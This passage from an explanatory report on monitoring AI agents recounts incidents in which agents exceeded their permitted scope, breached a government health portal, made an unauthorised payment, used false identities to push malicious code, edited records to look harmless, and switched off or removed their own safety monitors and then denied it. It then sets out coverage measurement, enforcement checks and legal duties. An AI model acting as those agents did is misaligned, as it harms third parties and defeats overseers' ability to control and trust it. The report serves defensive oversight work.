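A second testing organisation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found its problem through the network. In July 2026 it was running cybersecurity exercises with seven models, and had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

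In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the GitHub proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. At OpenAI in June, by contrast, the tool raised an alert a day after agents had gained administrator access, but staff allowed the test to go on.

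AISI was partly lucky that the agent had used Tor. The test permitted internet access, so an ordinary connection to GitHub might not have stood out. Similarly, a gateway that checks only addresses can't distinguish one action from another at an approved site. Network monitoring raised the alarm, but AISI needed the transcript to work out what the agent had done. No purpose-built monitor was checking the transcripts during the runs. AISI acknowledges that such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing one.

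GitHub's pages also recorded the agent's activity, but the agent could change parts of that record. After somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. AISI discovered the full extent of this activity only by reviewing all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert readers.

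### The Medicare statistics portal

The records went unread for much longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent in an internal test was looking for information about public medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The timeline doesn't identify the tool the agent used, so it doesn't show whether the agent reached the portal through browser automation or another channel.

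OpenAI told the government by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The portal's operator might in principle have found traces of both the reads and the test file.

Neither side raised an alarm at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The record of this run had evidently survived, but nobody had recognised the incident in it before the review.

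OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the government. The company said it was validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff first read the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

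The breach was discovered through an email from OpenAI, not through the receiving system's records. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After the notification, Services Australia reviewed its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported, but it is unclear whether those logs contained enough information to trigger an alert in June.

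### Findings from October 2026

Later disclosures suggest that the delay in the Medicare case was not unusual for OpenAI. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. Most had occurred in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

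In another June case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The automated grader for its research task reviewed the work at the time and marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the agent had got the data. A deployer who has a program review every run still has to check what the program is designed to detect. OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all its traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.

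In two cases in October, OpenAI's agents interfered with monitors. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that both happened during internal coding work, on 3 and 6 October. In the first, an agent switched off a monitor's alerts. The monitor continued to record its findings, but nobody received them. In the second, a different agent removed a monitor from the software it was changing and then denied having done so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI had also found several monitored agents that had launched other workloads without monitoring. The company does not yet have a satisfactory explanation for the agents' behaviour.

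### Missing records and unread records

The four main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Channel | Records available | Who was watching | What raised the alarm | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Tools in a sandbox, with requests relayed by a package service | Transcripts, stored messages, security alerts, Hugging Face's own records | Security staff at both companies; no live monitor on the agents' reasoning | At OpenAI, scanning, an outage and unusual account activity | 23 days from the June alert to the link |
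| Long-running model | Tools in a sandbox, including a public GitHub request | Transcripts and the GitHub page | OpenAI's staff and a scanner for single actions | Monitoring of limited internal use | An hour to find a way out of the sandbox in the GitHub case; detection time not published |
| UK test runs | Internet access from a sandbox | Transcripts, network traffic and GitHub pages | General security monitoring | Data leaving through Tor | Up to three days to detect, then an hour to stop |
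| Medicare portal | Not established | OpenAI's run records and some government logs | Nobody who recognised the access | OpenAI's retrospective review | Almost eight weeks to find, then four to disclose |

In these incidents, restarts left gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts, altered tool calls hid what had run, and some workloads in October had no monitor. But the most harmful delays happened because nobody read, understood or passed on the records that did exist. Adding a sixth log to the five monitoring points would not have changed the decision on 27 June or brought OpenAI's email to the right person at Services Australia sooner.

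Missing records may be more common than that pattern suggests. An incident that leaves no record is hard to discover and harder to publish, so the known cases will tend to be ones where somebody could eventually find the evidence. In most of them, OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer, which made the evidence easier to assemble.

Searching old records for incidents is expensive and finds them late. In October, Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. An organisation that learns in September what an agent did to its systems in June has gone three months without a reason to fix the flaw.

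## Measuring coverage and deciding who monitors what

A deployer can look for gaps in its monitoring before an incident exposes them. It needs a list of the systems its agents can reach, a count of the effects in those systems that match a record, and someone responsible for closing each gap.

### The action inventory

The list of systems has to come first, because nobody can measure coverage of a system they have forgotten. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about legal duties. It calls an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data, connected systems and affected people the "foundational compliance task" for the company that supplies the agent. The inventory is step 9 in the paper's numbered sequence, but the paper calls it foundational because the other duties depend on it.

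They support the claim by working through eight EU laws and asking what makes each one apply to an agent. In every case, the trigger is something the agent does outside itself. Two agents with the same internal design can therefore have very different duties. One that ranks job applicants falls under the strictest part of the EU's AI Act, while one that summarises meetings mostly has to meet disclosure rules. To find out which laws apply, Nannini and colleagues would ask four questions about each tool:

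1. Does it process personal data?
2. Does it interact with a connected product, such as a smart meter?
3. Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
4. Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance?

Monitoring needs more columns than this legal map. For each system, the deployer should also write down the channel, the credentials and who keeps the best record of the effect. The retailer's inventory might begin like this:

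| System | Channel | Credentials | What they permit | Who keeps the best record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Native function call | The retailer's API key | Refunds of any size | The payment company |
| Order database | Framework step | An account with write access | Changes to every order | The retailer |
| Courier's website | Browser | A login shared with staff | Bookings, cancellations and account settings | The courier |
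| Mail server | Queue | The mail program's account | Email to any address | The retailer |

The fourth column lists what the credentials permit, which is often much more than the agent's job requires. The refund agent's database account, for example, can change orders even if its declared tools only look them up. It is therefore safer to start from the credentials on the agents' machines and find the systems that accept them than to start from the tool list.

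An inventory can't list every sequence of actions. Nannini and colleagues point out that *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *kⁿ* paths, so five tools and ten steps already give almost ten million. The inventory also goes out of date when an agent finds and connects to new tools while running. They acknowledge that a supplier's legal assessment can then describe a set of tools the agent no longer uses. A deployer can avoid this problem by blocking new tools until somebody adds them to the inventory, but this makes the agent less flexible.

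### The coverage formula

With the inventory in hand, the deployer can ask each receiving system what the agents did there and compare the answer with its own records:

coverage = matched effects ÷ effects confirmed at the receiving systems

An effect counts as matched if a monitored record identifies both the effect and the model output or workflow step that caused it. Each record can match only one effect. In the double refund, the payment company confirmed two payments, but the provider's log could match only one, so coverage of that case was 50%.

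Suppose the retailer's agents now also order stock, and the receiving systems confirm 1,000 effects in one day. Of these, 700 are small refunds made through native function calls, 150 are order changes made by the framework, 100 are courier bookings made in a browser, and 50 are supplier payments sent through a queue. The retailer monitors only its model provider's log.

The log matches all 700 refunds, assuming every refund tool returns the payment company's reference number. It matches 60 of the framework's order changes, because the other 90 came from retries and workflow steps. It also matches the 40 bookings where a screenshot happened to include the courier's reference. It matches none of the supplier payments, because the log ends when the queue accepts them. The total is 800 matches out of 1,000, or 80%.

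The figure treats a £4.99 refund and a supplier payment as equally important. To correct this, the retailer can give each effect a severity weight:

weighted coverage = total weight of matched effects ÷ total weight of confirmed effects

| Channel | Confirmed effects | Matched | Weight of each | Total weight | Matched weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native function calls | 700 | 700 | 1 | 700 | 700 |
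| Framework | 150 | 60 | 2 | 300 | 120 |
| Browser | 100 | 40 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| Queue | 50 | 0 | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | | 2,000 | 1,020 |

Coverage falls to 1,020 ÷ 2,000, or 51%. The weights also change what the retailer should fix first. If every change counts equally, the framework is the largest gap, since recording its 90 missing changes would add nine percentage points and recording the queue's 50 supplier payments would add five. With weights, recording the framework's changes would still add nine points, but recording the queue's payments would add 25.

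The weights are a judgement, and a team that wants a good score can choose weights that raise it. If the supplier payments had a weight of 20 instead of 10, coverage would be about 41%. The retailer should therefore fix the weights before it measures anything and publish the unweighted figure next to the weighted one. It should also weight individual effects rather than channels, because a £5,000 refund made through a native function call should have a weight far above 1. This example uses one weight per channel only because each channel carries one kind of action.

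Some receiving systems won't share their records. If the courier refuses, the retailer can't confirm the 100 bookings. Leaving them out of the calculation would raise its unweighted coverage from 80% to 84%, so losing access to evidence would look like an improvement. Reporting those bookings separately as unconfirmed is more honest. Reads raise a similar problem, because many systems record changes well but keep poor records of who looked at what.

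### Tests with marked actions

The retailer can also test its monitoring directly by having agents take harmless actions that contain a unique marker and then searching the monitoring records for that marker.

1. It chooses one safe action for each channel, such as a one-penny refund to its own test account or an email to an inbox it owns. For the browser, it arranges with the courier to book and cancel an empty parcel.
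2. It puts a marker in each action, such as the invented order number TEST-0417, that appears nowhere else.
3. The agents perform the actions at times that the monitoring staff don't know in advance.
4. Somebody confirms with each receiving system that the action took effect.
5. They search the monitored records for the marker and note how long it took to appear and whether the record identifies the agent.

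Some tests should include deliberate faults. The assurance framework from Paduraru and colleagues injects faults where agents call outside services, for example by making a service time out or return an incomplete reply. A tester could delay the reply to a marked refund and, if the agent sends the refund again, check whether the retailer's records contain both payments or only one.

Other tests should be actions that ought to raise an alarm, such as a marked refund to the test account for far more than the limit. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, says that having plenty of logs doesn't amount to visibility, and that the real test is whether a company would catch an agent misbehaving. That is the right test, though he overstates his example when he says OpenAI caught none of its agents' activity,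 since a security tool did raise an alert in June. Searching for markers alone wouldn't show whether the retailer would catch a misbehaving agent, so it should also record whether a person received the alarm and what that person did next.

A few successful tests don't show that the monitor catches nearly every booking. If it misses 14% of bookings, it will still find all 20 marked bookings about one time in 20. The retailer would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence. Even then, the result only applies if ordinary bookings resemble the marked ones. Tests that always run on a quiet Sunday, for example, are weak evidence of how the monitor performs on a busy Monday.

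The formula needs a second method, reconciliation, in which the retailer asks the payment company for every refund on its account and matches them to its own records. Any refund without a record is a gap in coverage. Records with no matching refund are also worth checking, because the action may have failed or may still be waiting in a queue. The retailer should therefore run the comparison after overnight jobs have finished.

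If staff and agents used the same credentials, refunds by employees would also appear as gaps. In the same ITPro article, Paul Cragg, the chief technology officer of NormCyber, advises companies to give each agent its own account. He recommends this for security, but it also makes the denominator of the coverage formula much easier to count.

Marked actions only test channels that the retailer knows about. Reconciliation can also reveal channels it overlooked. For example, if an agent issues refunds through the payment company's website instead of its API, the refunds still appear in the company's list. But neither method finds effects at a receiving system that isn't in the inventory. If the agents also uploaded 200 files to a storage service that nobody had listed, true coverage would be 800 out of 1,200, or about 67%, but the retailer would still report 80%.

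Network and operating-system monitors can narrow this gap by listing destinations that aren't in the inventory. Blocking those destinations by default narrows it further. Neither measure would necessarily have exposed the message store that OpenAI's agents built, because the package service was an approved destination and the agents used it in an unapproved way. Coverage can therefore only be measured for known systems, so a deployer that reports 100% coverage should state which systems it counted.

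### Recording an action and stopping it

A retailer that recorded all 1,000 effects could still be unable to prevent any of them, because recording and stopping need different equipment. An operating-system monitor may record every file that an agent deletes but be unable to prevent the deletions. A firewall may block an upload without recording which agent attempted it.

To stop an action, the deployer needs a policy enforcement point, a check outside the model that allows, holds or refuses the action before it takes effect. Surapani and colleagues put this check at the moment an agent invokes a tool. They apply complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system checks every attempt at access when it happens. The alternative is to give the agent a broad credential at the start and assume that every use of it is acceptable.

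Suppose the retailer allows refunds of up to £10, requires an employee's approval for larger refunds up to £50, and forbids anything above that. A refund would then proceed as follows.

1. The model outputs a refund call, and the harness passes it to the enforcement point instead of the payment company.
2. The enforcement point looks up which agent made the call, which customer it is serving, and how much that customer has already received.
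3. It compares these facts with the rules.
4. If the rules allow the refund, the enforcement point adds the payment credential and sends the request. If they require approval, it stores the request and notifies an employee. If they forbid the refund, it returns an error to the model.
5. It records the decision and the rule behind it.

The agent never holds the payment credential, so it can't simply bypass the check. Nannini and colleagues stress that a prompt instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. They recommend leaving the forbidden operation out of the tool's interface. For example, an agent that summarises email should have permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything.

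The amount is not always enough to judge an action. Surapani and colleagues would also have the check consider the source of the content that prompted it. If a sentence in a customer's complaint told the agent to refund the whole order, the request might fall within every limit but still not be validly authorised. Their review of 89 sources lists aggregation limits, which restrict what separately permitted steps may add up to, among the main unsolved problems. For example, a rule that allows refunds of up to £10 would also allow 1,000 of them in an afternoon unless something kept a running total.

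Each channel offers a different place for the check.

| Channel | Where a check can hold the action | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Native function call | Between the harness and the tool's code | Further operations inside the tool |
| Tool run by the model provider | On the provider's servers, with the limits it offers | Anything those limits don't cover |
| Framework | Around each step that changes an outside system, including retries and error handlers | Requests from model-written code that has its own network access |
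| Browser | In the browser driver, or where the browser's requests leave the machine | Side effects of a permitted click, or the meaning of an unfamiliar request |
| Queue | Before the message enters the queue, and again before the consumer acts on it | Changes after the last check |

The second check on a queue is worth doing, because only a check on Wednesday morning could catch a delivery date that the courier changed overnight.

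An agent can keep working while one of its actions is held for approval. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software work out which planned steps depend on the held action, suspend only those, and check them again against current information when somebody approves the action. For example, an agent waiting for permission to refund £30 could still book a courier, but it would have to delay an apology that mentions the refund.

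The deployer must also decide what happens when the enforcement point fails. Letting actions continue leaves the agents unchecked, while stopping all actions makes customers wait for their refunds. The retailer could use the severity weights to decide which actions to stop. For example, it could let £4.99 refunds continue and hold every supplier payment until the check works again.

### Dividing the work

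No single organisation can do all of this, because the monitoring points belong to different companies. It makes sense to give each party the tasks that depend on something only it can see or change.

| Party | What it can change | What it should take on |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its API, the tools it runs, and access to the model | Watch for misuse across customers; record and limit its own tools; give each response and call a lasting identifier |
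| Framework maker | The default settings that many deployers inherit | Record every attempt; make it easy to add a check around each step; don't retry payments by default |
| Deployer | Credentials, rules, network access and tool code | Keep the inventory; run the enforcement points; link the records; name a person to respond |
| Receiving system | What it stores with each action, and which actions it accepts | Offer separate accounts for agents; save the deployer's identifier; recognise repeated requests; let deployers check outcomes |

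Most of the monitoring falls to the deployer, because it chooses the agents' tools and holds the credentials. Evgeny Zaretskov, the chief security officer of SOFTSWISS, similarly argues in the ITPro article that a company remains accountable for what a system does if it selected the system, connected it and decided what it was allowed to do.

The framework maker's task brings the most benefit for the work involved. If one widely used framework recorded every retry by default, thousands of deployers would have a record of their agents' retries without doing anything. The operator of the receiving system has the least reason to help, because it would do the work and the deployer would get most of the benefit. Large customers can ask for agent accounts and saved identifiers in their contracts. A small retailer probably has to choose a payment company that already offers them.

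Tasks that involve two parties are the easiest to miss. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal, for example, first went to an inbox for tips from the public. Each row of the inventory should therefore name an employee responsible for the system and a contact at the organisation that runs it. The employee needs the authority to stop the agent and any queue it has filled.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

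The EU AI Act makes part of this division a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for. Typical high-risk uses are hiring, credit checks, critical infrastructure and safety functions in some regulated products. The late-parcel agent would probably not be high-risk, but it could become so under the credit rules if the retailer also used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments.

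In the Act, "provider" means the company that supplies the finished AI system, which may be different from the model provider. A retailer that builds its own hiring agent on a rented model can be both provider and deployer.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to *Article 12* in the European Commission's online edition. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation, according to *Article 12 Record-Keeping* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers must keep the logs they control, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Eduverse's unofficial copy of the text.

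Deployers have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* lists. For a high-risk system, they must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise
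- suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, without undue delay, if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore introduce a hiring agent in November 2027 and stay outside the logging rules as long as it does not significantly change the agent's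 design. Agents often gain new tools, so companies will probably argue about whether adding one is a significant change.

Complying with these articles wouldn't guarantee good coverage. They require logs that serve certain purposes, but Article 12 sets no minimum share of external effects that the logs must cover. A company has to keep only the logs under its own control, which leaves out the courier's records. Nannini and colleagues add that companies offering tools to agents fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories. The Act does require written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and the 2026 regulation added breaches of that duty to the offences that can lead to fines. But when an agent finds a tool while running, there is no such agreement with the company that offers the tool.

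Nannini and colleagues also claim that no current agent framework, including LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, produces an audit trail that meets Article 12. They report no test of the three, and the technical standards that will detail the requirement were still drafts when they wrote. The claim is best read as a warning that switching on a framework's tracing may not be enough to comply.

### Cost, alert overload and surveillance

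All this monitoring is expensive. Full browser records alone could fill terabytes a year for a medium-sized retailer, and reading records costs more than storing them. OpenAI can spend half a million dollars a day searching its old runs, but a company with ten employees can't assign one of them to compare ledgers. An agent isn't worth having if monitoring it costs more than it saves, so a company that small may realistically have to choose between using no agent and using one without thorough monitoring.

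More monitoring can also make people less attentive, because false alarms wear them out. Suppose two of the retailer's 1,000 daily effects are harmful, and its monitor flags both of them along with 3% of the harmless ones. Employees then receive about 32 alerts a day, 30 of them false, and checking them all at ten minutes each takes more than five hours. After a month of this, a tired employee may well dismiss the two real alerts, even though the monitor caught every harmful effect.

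The objection about surveillance is harder to answer, because it applies even when the monitoring works well. A complete record of the retailer's agents contains customers' complaints, addresses and payments. If employees work through an agent, the record also contains their questions, abandoned drafts and working hours, and a manager could use it to judge them. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests to a model directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring its training, and that the law on monitoring requests lags behind the technology. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that reads email to draft replies already comes under EU rules on the confidentiality of communications. A monitor that copies those emails into a log could raise the same legal question. Surveillance may also reduce coverage, because employees who feel watched can move their work to a private agent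 on their own phone, where the company has no records.

Storing full records for only some effects partly addresses the objection about cost. The retailer can store them for the 150 of its 1,000 daily effects that have a weight of 5 or 10, and for a random tenth of the other 850, for a total of 235 full records a day. For the rest, it can keep a short entry with the time, agent, action and reference number. The weights may be wrong, so the random sample helps the retailer find serious problems among actions considered trivial.

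Redaction reduces what a curious manager or a thief could learn from the log. Paduraru and colleagues would store only identifiers, hashes and redacted parameters, which is often enough to check whether an action followed the rules. Simple hashes give little protection when there are few possible values. The retailer's order numbers have five digits, so anyone with the log could hash all 100,000 possibilities in moments and find the match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this if the key is stored elsewhere. Redaction can also hinder an investigation. If the agent emailed the wrong person, an investigator who has only a keyed hash of the address can confirm that it was wrong but can't tell who received the email.

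Matching monitoring to severity reduces alert overload the most. If the retailer sends immediate alerts only for the 150 more serious effects, a 3% false alarm rate produces four or five false alerts a day, which take less than an hour to check. The other 850 wait for the daily reconciliation, so the retailer has to accept that a harmful refund among them might go unnoticed until the next morning. The same approach suits approvals. Nannini and colleagues argue that requiring approval for all financial actions is too coarse a rule, because it slows routine payments and gives risky ones no extra attention.

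These replies address cost and alerts better than surveillance, because even redacted, selective records are still records of an employee's work. The deployer can limit their use by stating in advance what they are for, restricting who may open them, logging each access, and deleting them on a fixed date. It can also monitor the agent's effects closely, and the employee's conversation with the agent only when an effect needs explaining. The investigator would then sometimes lack the reason for an action, which is acceptable for a £4.99 refund but may not be for a supplier payment.
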